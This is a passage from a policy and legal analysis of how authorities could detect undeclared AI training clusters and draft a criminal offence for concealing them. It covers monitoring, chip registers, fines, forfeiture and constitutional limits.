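| Power meter for a day, all five using the strongest disguise | 4 | 1 | 4 in 5 |

The row for chip counters simplifies by treating each site as a single chip, but it still shows why high accuracy in an experiment can be misleading. Most of the runs in that experiment were training, while very few of these 1,000 sites are running training.

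Watching a site for longer helps only if the authority combines the readings. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an authority that reacted to every alarm would get about three false alarms a day from each honest site. The day-long test adds up the evidence and raises an alarm only when an honest site would be very unlikely to produce the total.

Even a reliable alarm shows only that the power draw has a regular rhythm, which can also come from some scientific programs, some kinds of bulk inference, and the chips' own power management. The alarm also doesn't show how large the run is. This seriously limits its use under the EU and American state laws, which allow training and attach duties only above a threshold, because a site that lawfully trains small models would set it off constantly. The meter is therefore most useful where an operator claims to do no training at all.

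An alarm can justify an inspection, in which inspectors visit the site, ask what is running and compare the answer with the job records. If the finding is ambiguous, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests first asking for clarification. The authority could then investigate further, demand closer monitoring or have the operator pause the cluster. To secure a conviction, a prosecutor would still need training logs or a witness to prove the size of the run and show that a manager deliberately hid it.

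### Accounting for every chip-hour

An authority could also ask an operator to show that its chips were used for something other than hidden training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which the operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs to check that the register is accurate, then work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained.

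In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the register accounts for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 are enough for about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% gap is enough to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations every month. Large sites therefore need more precise accounts than small ones.

Rerunning a job requires the operator's code and data, which are valuable trade secrets. Rival governments would need a data centre that they both trusted not to leak the code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI data centres could be possible within a few years if governments first made a serious effort to build and install the monitoring hardware. A national authority checking a company on its own territory has an easier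 task, because it can order the company to grant access.

### Finding a site that nobody has declared

These methods work only if the authority knows where the site is. Epoch AI has located large AI data centres using public sources, including permits, company documents and satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, these sites hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, so at least 12.6 million have a known owner but no location in its catalogue.

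The 15% is a poor measure of what a government could achieve, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not compel anyone to answer. An official who knows that a company owns 50,000 chips can ask where they are. The other 4.5 million chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further research could trace many of them but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, although they could equally be scattered among thousands of small owners.

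404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. xAI installed turbines for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi. An official who checked only Tennessee's turbine permits could have missed them.

### Why detection weakens as thresholds fall

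Cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image because AI chips give off so much heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a building that small rarely has large cooling towers. Smaller clusters look much more like ordinary businesses. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three sizes, using a rough figure of one kilowatt per chip:

| Cluster | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
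|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at many hospitals | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites are also harder to identify from electricity records. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, though it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A load of 0.1 megawatts could belong to any of a huge number of ordinary businesses.

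Smaller sites also mean more sites to check. If an authority monitored 30,000 sites instead of 1,000, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms instead of 10, and inspectors would spend most of their time visiting innocent companies.

As algorithms improve, a law aimed at a fixed level of capability has to lower its compute threshold, eventually covering clusters that satellites can't reliably identify. BIS's 2024 proposal, with a threshold of about 101,000 H100s on the 16-bit reading, would have been much easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a cluster of that size as difficult to conceal, but it can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

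### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that authorities should concentrate on tracking chips. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a government could easily hide it. Several such sites could train one model together. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so an authority could record each new chip there and follow it to its buyer.

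Under one proposal, owners would register each chip and its location, and update the register after every sale. Inspectors would visit the sites and check a random sample. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at one site but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen chips has a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If the company has moved only 100, the chance is 26%, and the inspector would need to look for about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The inspector should also make each chip perform a calculation, because a dummy server can carry a real serial number.

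Cameras could monitor the chips between visits. Eventually, a trusted server might check each chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would mean the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Each chip would need a secret key that its owner could not copy to another machine. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that keys secure enough to resist a government were at least two years away.

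A register that begins tracking chips at the factory misses those already in circulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 85,000 H100s that $3 billion would buy, which is the value of the hardware in the Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases.

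These proposals mostly assume that a government is hiding the cluster. Hiding one is harder for a company evading its own government, because officials can demand records from its suppliers, bank and electricity company. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation.

### People who know about the site

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only supplementary tools, because a determined operator could avoid them. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. None of these methods needs new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

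Hundreds of people typically work on a large model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that technicians, equipment sellers and cooling engineers also help set up and run data centres, and suggests interviewing them about undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous ways to report secret projects.

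To earn an award like those for reporting ship pollution, employees would have to recognise a violation. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their company has told the authority, in confidence. An engineer who had worked on a large training run could then notice if the company had left it out. They also want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, so that a company can't easily keep its staff from talking.

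By taking over more research work, AI could reduce the number of researchers who know about a project. People would probably still build and maintain the data centres, but SB 53's specific whistleblower protection would not cover most of them.

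## What an offence of running a concealed cluster would need to contain

A technician's report of a hidden cluster can lead to a criminal case only if the law required someone to declare the cluster. None of the laws described so far contains a complete offence of hiding a cluster, but banking, shipping, export and sanctions law already contain most of the elements.

### The duty and the prohibited acts

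A company can lawfully stay silent about a cluster unless it has a duty to report it, so the statute must first create that duty. BIS's 2024 proposal is the model because it would have required companies to report even if officials had not contacted them first. The new duty, however, should last as long as the company controls the chips.

The closest model for the prohibited acts is the EU's law on sanctions. *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) requires member states to criminalise four ways of hiding frozen assets: moving the assets to conceal them, lying about who ultimately owns them, failing to report them, and withholding information about them learned through professional work. Each has a counterpart in compute. An operator can put chips in the name of an unrelated business, lie about who controls them, or fail to report them, and a compute provider can withhold what it knows about a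 customer.

A compute offence also needs to cover structuring, for which banking law provides a model, and obstruction. An operator could report a cluster accurately and then mislead the inspector, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly tried to do with dummy servers. The directive requires member states to punish anyone who helps with its offences, and a compute law should do the same, since running 10,000 chips requires a building and a power supply, which others may provide.

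### Threshold, state of mind and territory

Aggregate TPP, the capacity measure in the US remote-access rule, suits a criminal threshold because an H100 has the same score in 8-bit and 16-bit formats. A threshold of 150 million TPP would equal the capacity of about 9,500 H100s. A cluster of that size needs about ten months to complete 10^26 operations, and its cooling equipment is usually large enough to see in satellite images.

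The directive lets member states exempt breaches worth less than €10,000, but linked breaches of the same kind count together if the same offender committed them. A compute law should not require the offender to be the same, because four sister companies that split a cluster between them would count as four offenders. The law should add up all chips under common control, as it would training runs.

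The main offence should require that the defendant knew about both the cluster and the duty to report it. Knowledge of a legal duty can be hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors had to prove that a gambler knew it was illegal to structure cash transactions to avoid bank reports. Requiring sellers to give every large buyer written notice of the reporting duty would provide evidence of that knowledge. "Knowledge" should include awareness that a fact is highly probable, as it does in export law. Splitting a cluster should be a crime only if the purpose was to prevent a report.

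Suppliers and landlords know less, so recklessness is a fairer standard for them. The directive requires only "serious negligence" for trade in military and certain dual-use goods. A dealer in such goods should expect to check the buyer, and a company that rents out thousands of AI chips is in much the same position.

The directive requires each member state to prosecute offences committed wholly or partly on its territory, and offences committed by its nationals anywhere. A member state may also cover offences committed abroad for the benefit of a company established on its territory. A compute law needs all of these provisions, plus a rule for foreign subsidiaries.

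### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, written to test these elements. It does not come from any statute or bill.

**Illustrative clause.** (1) Anyone who controls a large cluster must report its size, location and owner to the Authority within 14 days, and again every three months. A named director must sign each report. (2) A large cluster is any group of AI chips, owned or rented, at one or more sites, that works, or can work, on one task and has a combined TPP above 150,000,000. Chips under common control count together unless the companies show that they operate separately. (3) Anyone who sells, rents out or houses AI chips with a combined TPP above 15,000,000 for a customer must first give the customer written notice of the duty in (1). They must also obtain a report number or a signed statement that the customer has nothing to report. (4) A person commits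 an offence by: (a) failing to report a large cluster, knowing of the cluster and the duty; (b) knowingly giving false information to the Authority or to anyone acting under (3); (c) dividing chips between companies, sites or suppliers in order to prevent a report; (d) knowingly obstructing an inspection or destroying records; or (e) supplying or housing a large cluster, reckless as to whether its controller is committing one of these offences. (5) A company commits an offence if its employee, agent or subsidiary commits an offence under (4) to benefit the company, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent this. (6) This clause covers clusters in this country, clusters abroad that anyone directs from this country, and clusters abroad under the control of its nationals, its companies or their subsidiaries. (7) A person who files a complete report before learning of an inquiry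 has a defence to (4)(a), but must still pay any civil penalty.

The director's signature settles who is responsible. One ship-pollution prosecution failed on that question. A careless breach of (1) or (3) would lead to a civil penalty but no criminal charge.

### Four tests of the clause

Suppose a university spin-off counts its 9,000 H100s but forgets another 600 in an older building. It files nothing, although its true total is 152 million TPP, just above the threshold. The company pays a civil penalty for reporting late, but nobody has committed an offence because nobody knew that it had a large cluster. If an engineer had emailed the correct total to a manager who replied "leave the old building out", the manager would have committed the offence in (4)(a).

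A developer could set up a shell company with no staff and have it rent 4,000 H100s from each of three compute providers. Each provider would see about 63 million TPP, well below the threshold, but the total would be 190 million. If the shell company ran one task on all three groups of chips, it could complete 10^26 operations in about eight months. The rental would cost about $140 million at a realistic $2 per chip-hour, or $70 million at $1, a price Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic.

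Under (3), each provider has to ask for a report number or a signed statement. The shell must either report the cluster or give three false signed statements, and whoever signs them can go to prison. The developer is liable under (5) if the shell is its subsidiary. If a friend of the chief executive owns the shell, prosecutors would have to show that the developer controlled the chips, perhaps from payments or the accounts its engineers used.

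A warehouse owner rents the building to a tenant with 12,000 H100s and never asks what the machines are for. The owner has broken (3), but the offence in (4)(e) requires at least recklessness. A jury might find the owner reckless if the tenant had asked to put the electricity account in a false name.

This test shows a fault in the drafting, because a landlord does not know a tenant's TPP and would say so in court. Landlords need a threshold in megawatts, which they can read from the electricity supply contract. The 15 million TPP in (3) corresponds to about 950 H100s, or 1.3 megawatts.

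The offence would not, and should not, cover a foreign developer whose owners, staff and chips are all abroad. It would apply if the company rents chips in this country or if someone here directs the training run. If the company only sells its model here, the country would need a different duty, such as requiring an annual certificate of large training runs. It could then punish false certificates in the way American courts punish false ship records. Prosecuting foreign managers also depends on extradition, so the maximum sentence has to be more than one year.

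The defence in (7) would let a company with 100,000 H100s hide them for 29 days, finish a run of 10^26 operations and then report, so the civil penalty must take away whatever the company gained from the delay. The EU directive treats cooperation only as a reason for a lighter sentence, and only if the offender's information helps the authorities find evidence or other offenders. That seems right for people who lied or split their chips. A full defence is worth the risk for people who only failed to report, because a late report is very useful to an authority that doesn't know about the cluster.

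### What a fine has to exceed

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million by hiding a cluster and has a 20% chance of being caught. If it did this five times, it would expect to gain $2.5 billion and be caught once, so the fine must exceed $2.5 billion to make hiding unprofitable. In general, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, a way of reasoning that the economist Gary Becker popularised in 1968. If the court also confiscates the $500 million, a fine above $2 billion is enough.

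The fine needed to deter a concealed cluster depends on the chance of detection. To deter a gain of $500 million, the fine has to exceed $10 billion if the chance is 5%, but only $1 billion if it is 50%. Deterring a gain of $1.25 billion would take a fine of $6.25 billion at a 20% chance and $2.5 billion at 50%. If paying informants raised the chance from 20% to 50%, it would therefore do as much as adding $3.75 billion to the fine.

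Existing fines are far below the target in nearly every case:

| Law | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000 | 250,000 violations |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 2,500 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of about $83 billion |
| EU sanctions directive, for concealment | At least 5% of turnover, or at least €40 million | Turnover of $50 billion at the 5% minimum |
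| US export law, civil penalty | Twice the value of the transaction | A transaction of $1.25 billion |
| General US sentencing law | Twice the gain, if higher than the fixed maximum | A gain of $1.25 billion |

The fine in the last row, twice the gain, deters a company only if the chance of detection is above 50%, even though the fine rises with the gain.

The $500 million is an assumption, and it may be much too high if the law only requires reporting. A company gains little by hiding a cluster if reporting it would do the company no harm. It gains much more if a report would lead to a pause, an expensive safety test or the loss of smuggled chips. The penalty for hiding therefore has to be higher when the rules that follow a report are stricter. The chance of detection is also unknown, so a legislature should not present a figure calculated this way as exact.

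### Why a shell company defeats a percentage

The shell company in the second test controls chips worth $300 million but has no turnover, so a fine of 5% of turnover would be zero. The AI Act has a fallback of €15 million. Under the European Union directive, each member state chooses between a percentage and a fixed amount, so a country that chose the percentage could end up with no meaningful fine for a new shell. The directive's preamble suggests special rules for this case, such as using turnover from a different year, but a company created for one training run may not have had turnover in any year.

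A compute law could instead base the maximum fine on the value of the cluster's chips, whether owned or rented. At five times that value, the maximum for the shell company would be $1.5 billion. But the shell has no money, so a large fine achieves nothing unless the parent company is also liable.

Forfeiture works better when the offender owns the hardware. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $2.5 billion, the same as the fine in the example, and the government can collect by seizing the chips. Ten thousand would be worth only $250 million, and chips lose value while the case goes through the courts. Forfeiture is also useless against the shell company, which rents its chips from three providers that may have done nothing wrong.

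American courts might also limit forfeiture. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who had tried to leave the country with $357,144 without reporting it. The money was lawful, and the Court held that taking all of it would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, partly because he had deprived the government only of information. The owner of a concealed cluster would cite this ruling. Prosecutors could reply that information about a cluster matters far more than information about a traveller's cash, and the statute should explain why. Their case would be stronger if the owner had also lied to inspectors or used the cluster for a prohibited run.

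### Making the parent pay

A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's crimes. The EU directive makes a company liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allows an employee to commit it. That covers careless supervision, but a parent could argue that its managers had no authority over the subsidiary's staff.

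Britain has a stronger model. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit it. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The fine is unlimited. According to the law firm Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025), the offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and can apply to organisations abroad if the fraud has a link to the UK.

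A shell company could fall outside the Act's definition of "large", which requires an organisation to have met two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A shell that owns 10,000 H100s has assets of about $250 million but no turnover or staff, so it meets only one condition. If it belongs to a large group, however, the Act adds up the whole group's figures, so the parent is covered. A compute law should drop the size test, since anyone with 9,500 H100s is large enough to be covered.

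The defence of reasonable procedures is fair to a parent company deceived by a rogue subsidiary, and it gives honest companies a reason to keep an inventory of their chips. But companies could also try to rely on procedures that they write down and don't follow. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* describes suitable procedures but is only advisory, so courts will have to decide what is reasonable. For compute, a sensible minimum would be a group-wide register of chips and large rental contracts, with someone outside the AI team checking it against invoices.

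The British government can use regulations to extend the existing offence's list of frauds, but only to offences of dishonesty, certain money-laundering offences and offences similar to those already listed. Filing a false report about a cluster might qualify, but failing to report one probably would not.

### How long in prison?

Prison solves the problem of the penniless shell, because its director can serve a sentence even if the company cannot pay a fine.

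For assets worth at least €100,000, the directive requires countries to set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years for hiding them or lying about their owner, but only one year for failing to report them. Copying this difference would be a mistake, because it would give anyone hiding a cluster a reason to stay silent rather than file a false report, and silence is harder to detect.

A maximum of five years for both would match American law on structuring and false statements and would satisfy most extradition treaties. A maximum of twenty years, as in export law and the Sanders and Casar bill, seems excessive for concealment alone, since the cluster's work might be harmless. Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, so the extra fifteen years would probably deter few more people. If someone hides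 a cluster to carry out a banned training run, the law banning that run can set a higher penalty.

The directive usefully allows courts to disqualify a manager from similar positions, close the premises or wind up the company, and to impose a heavier sentence if documents were forged or evidence was destroyed. Prosecutors must generally have at least five years to bring the more serious cases. Under the illustrative clause, this period would restart with every missed quarterly report, so an operator could not escape prosecution by hiding a cluster until the period expired.

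### Fair notice and vague counting

In the 1950s, Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert had lived there for over seven years, and a jury convicted her of failing to register, although she said she had never heard of the rule. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed her conviction, holding that the city could not punish "wholly passive" conduct without showing that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty.

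A company that fails to report a cluster could make the same argument, but it would be weak. The Court distinguished Lambert's case from laws that regulate business, and buying 10,000 AI chips is not passive conduct. Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", and courts have rarely extended it. The written notice in (3) should remove most of the remaining doubt. Someone who bought smuggled chips would not receive it, but a person who goes to that much trouble to avoid official records will struggle to claim ignorance of the rules.

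Vagueness is the more practical problem. Engineers disagree about which operations count towards a model's training compute, so a defendant near a threshold of 10^26 operations could fairly say that the law did not tell them how to count. The illustrative clause avoids most of this problem by counting chips instead of operations. If a legislature also wants to punish false reports of training runs, it should publish a counting method and prosecute only large errors. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so criminal liability might start at 1.3×10^26 operations, with civil penalties from 10^26.

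The words "can work on one task" are open to argument, because almost any two computers with an internet connection can work together slowly. Regulations could add a presumption based on network speed. A company in doubt should be able to ask the Authority for a written answer and rely on it in court.

### Can a defendant refuse to report?

The Fifth Amendment protects people in the United States from having to incriminate themselves, and it has blocked prosecutions under registration laws before. Federal law once required bookmakers to register with the tax authorities and pay $50 a year. Gambling was illegal almost everywhere, and the tax authorities gave prosecutors lists of those who had paid. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a gambler who invoked the Fifth Amendment had a complete defence to a charge of failing to register.

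On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to owners of machine guns, sawn-off shotguns and similar weapons in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). Miles Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered firearm, and the government argued that this was different from failing to register one. The Court found that the two offences had the same elements, so the privilege was a defence to both. A compute law therefore cannot avoid the problem by renaming the offence "possession of an unreported cluster".

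Companies, however, have no privilege against self-incrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) traces this rule to a 1906 case. In *Braswell*, the president and sole shareholder of two small companies had to hand over their records even though the contents might incriminate him. The rule also covers limited liability companies, according to a court quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019). A one-person shell company therefore gains nothing by invoking the Fifth Amendment. Some scholars object that the amendment protects any "person" and that courts treat companies as persons for other purposes, but the rule has survived for over a century.

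The privilege could still matter to a director whose signature would amount to a confession, but the company can appoint someone else to sign. It could also matter to an individual who owns a cluster personally. A court would then probably ask whether the duty resembles ordinary business regulation. *Marchetti* identifies three features of records that the government can demand despite the privilege: the owner customarily keeps them, they have some public character, and the law concerns a field of regulation rather than a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". Cluster owners keep invoices and inventories anyway, and most are ordinary companies, so the first and third features are fairly easy to show. The public character of the records is more doubtful, because the Court said that a statutory demand for information does not make it public.

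A ban on large training runs would weaken this defence of the law. If possessing a large cluster usually meant that its owner was committing a crime, a report would look much more like the gambler's registration. A report from someone who knows that their chips were smuggled would also resemble that registration.

Congress has already dealt with this problem in firearms law. ATF's *National Firearms Act*, a history by the federal firearms agency, explains that after *Haynes* Congress removed the duty to register from people who already possessed unregistered weapons. It also barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of crimes committed before or at the time of registering. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amended law in 1971, noting that the person transferring the weapon registers it, not the person receiving it.

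A compute law can copy the revised firearms law's limit on evidence, so that prosecutors cannot use a report to convict whoever filed it of buying smuggled chips. They could still use the seller's invoices. The compute law could also require sellers to report large sales directly. But it should still require existing owners to report, because a compute authority wants late reports, and the revised firearms law gives existing gun owners no way to register late.

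European law protects companies a little more. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission can make a company hand over documents but cannot make it admit an infringement. A regulator should therefore be able to ask on a form how many chips a company controls, but could not ask whether the company has broken the law.

### Getting through the door

An authority that suspects a hidden cluster eventually has to enter the building. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to do so, even for business premises. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. It also held that a judge can grant one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against that site. Such warrants would work well for declared clusters, which an authority could visit by rotation or at random.

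Planned inspections don't cover undeclared sites, so officials would usually need evidence of an offence to search one, such as a witness, a purchase record or unexplained electricity use. A criminal offence of running a concealed cluster would therefore be useful before any trial, because without one officials may have no grounds for a search warrant. Officials can also observe sites from the air. In 1986 the US Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant.

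Some businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, are so heavily regulated that inspectors can enter without a warrant. Congress could try to add large data centres, but in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to include hotels and described the exception as narrow. A fast warrant procedure would be safer. Judges should also be able to order the operator to preserve its job records immediately.

### Clusters that belong to the state

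None of this would apply to a secret government project. The EU directive's definition of a "legal person" excludes states and public bodies exercising state authority, and national laws often contain similar exemptions. Even without an exemption, prosecutors would be unlikely to act against their own government.

A foreign government is even harder to prosecute. Its officials can usually claim immunity for official acts, and its courts will not extradite them. State-owned companies have less protection. In a 2023 case about a Turkish state bank, the US Supreme Court held that the foreign sovereign immunity statute does not shield such companies from criminal charges. A state-owned compute provider with offices in New York might therefore be prosecuted, but a military laboratory would not.

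At home, the law can at least stop private companies from pretending to have official permission. A contractor that runs a secret cluster for the government should be exempt from ordinary reporting only if a named official has approved the exemption in writing. The official should have to send a copy to a security-cleared inspector and to the legislative committee that oversees intelligence. Otherwise any company could tell its landlord and staff that the project was classified and that they must not ask about it.

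These reports would let someone outside the project compare its size and purpose with what ministers had approved, though they would not make the government answerable to a criminal court. Other countries would learn nothing from them, so governments would have to agree to inspections by treaty or rely on their intelligence agencies to find out about one another's clusters.
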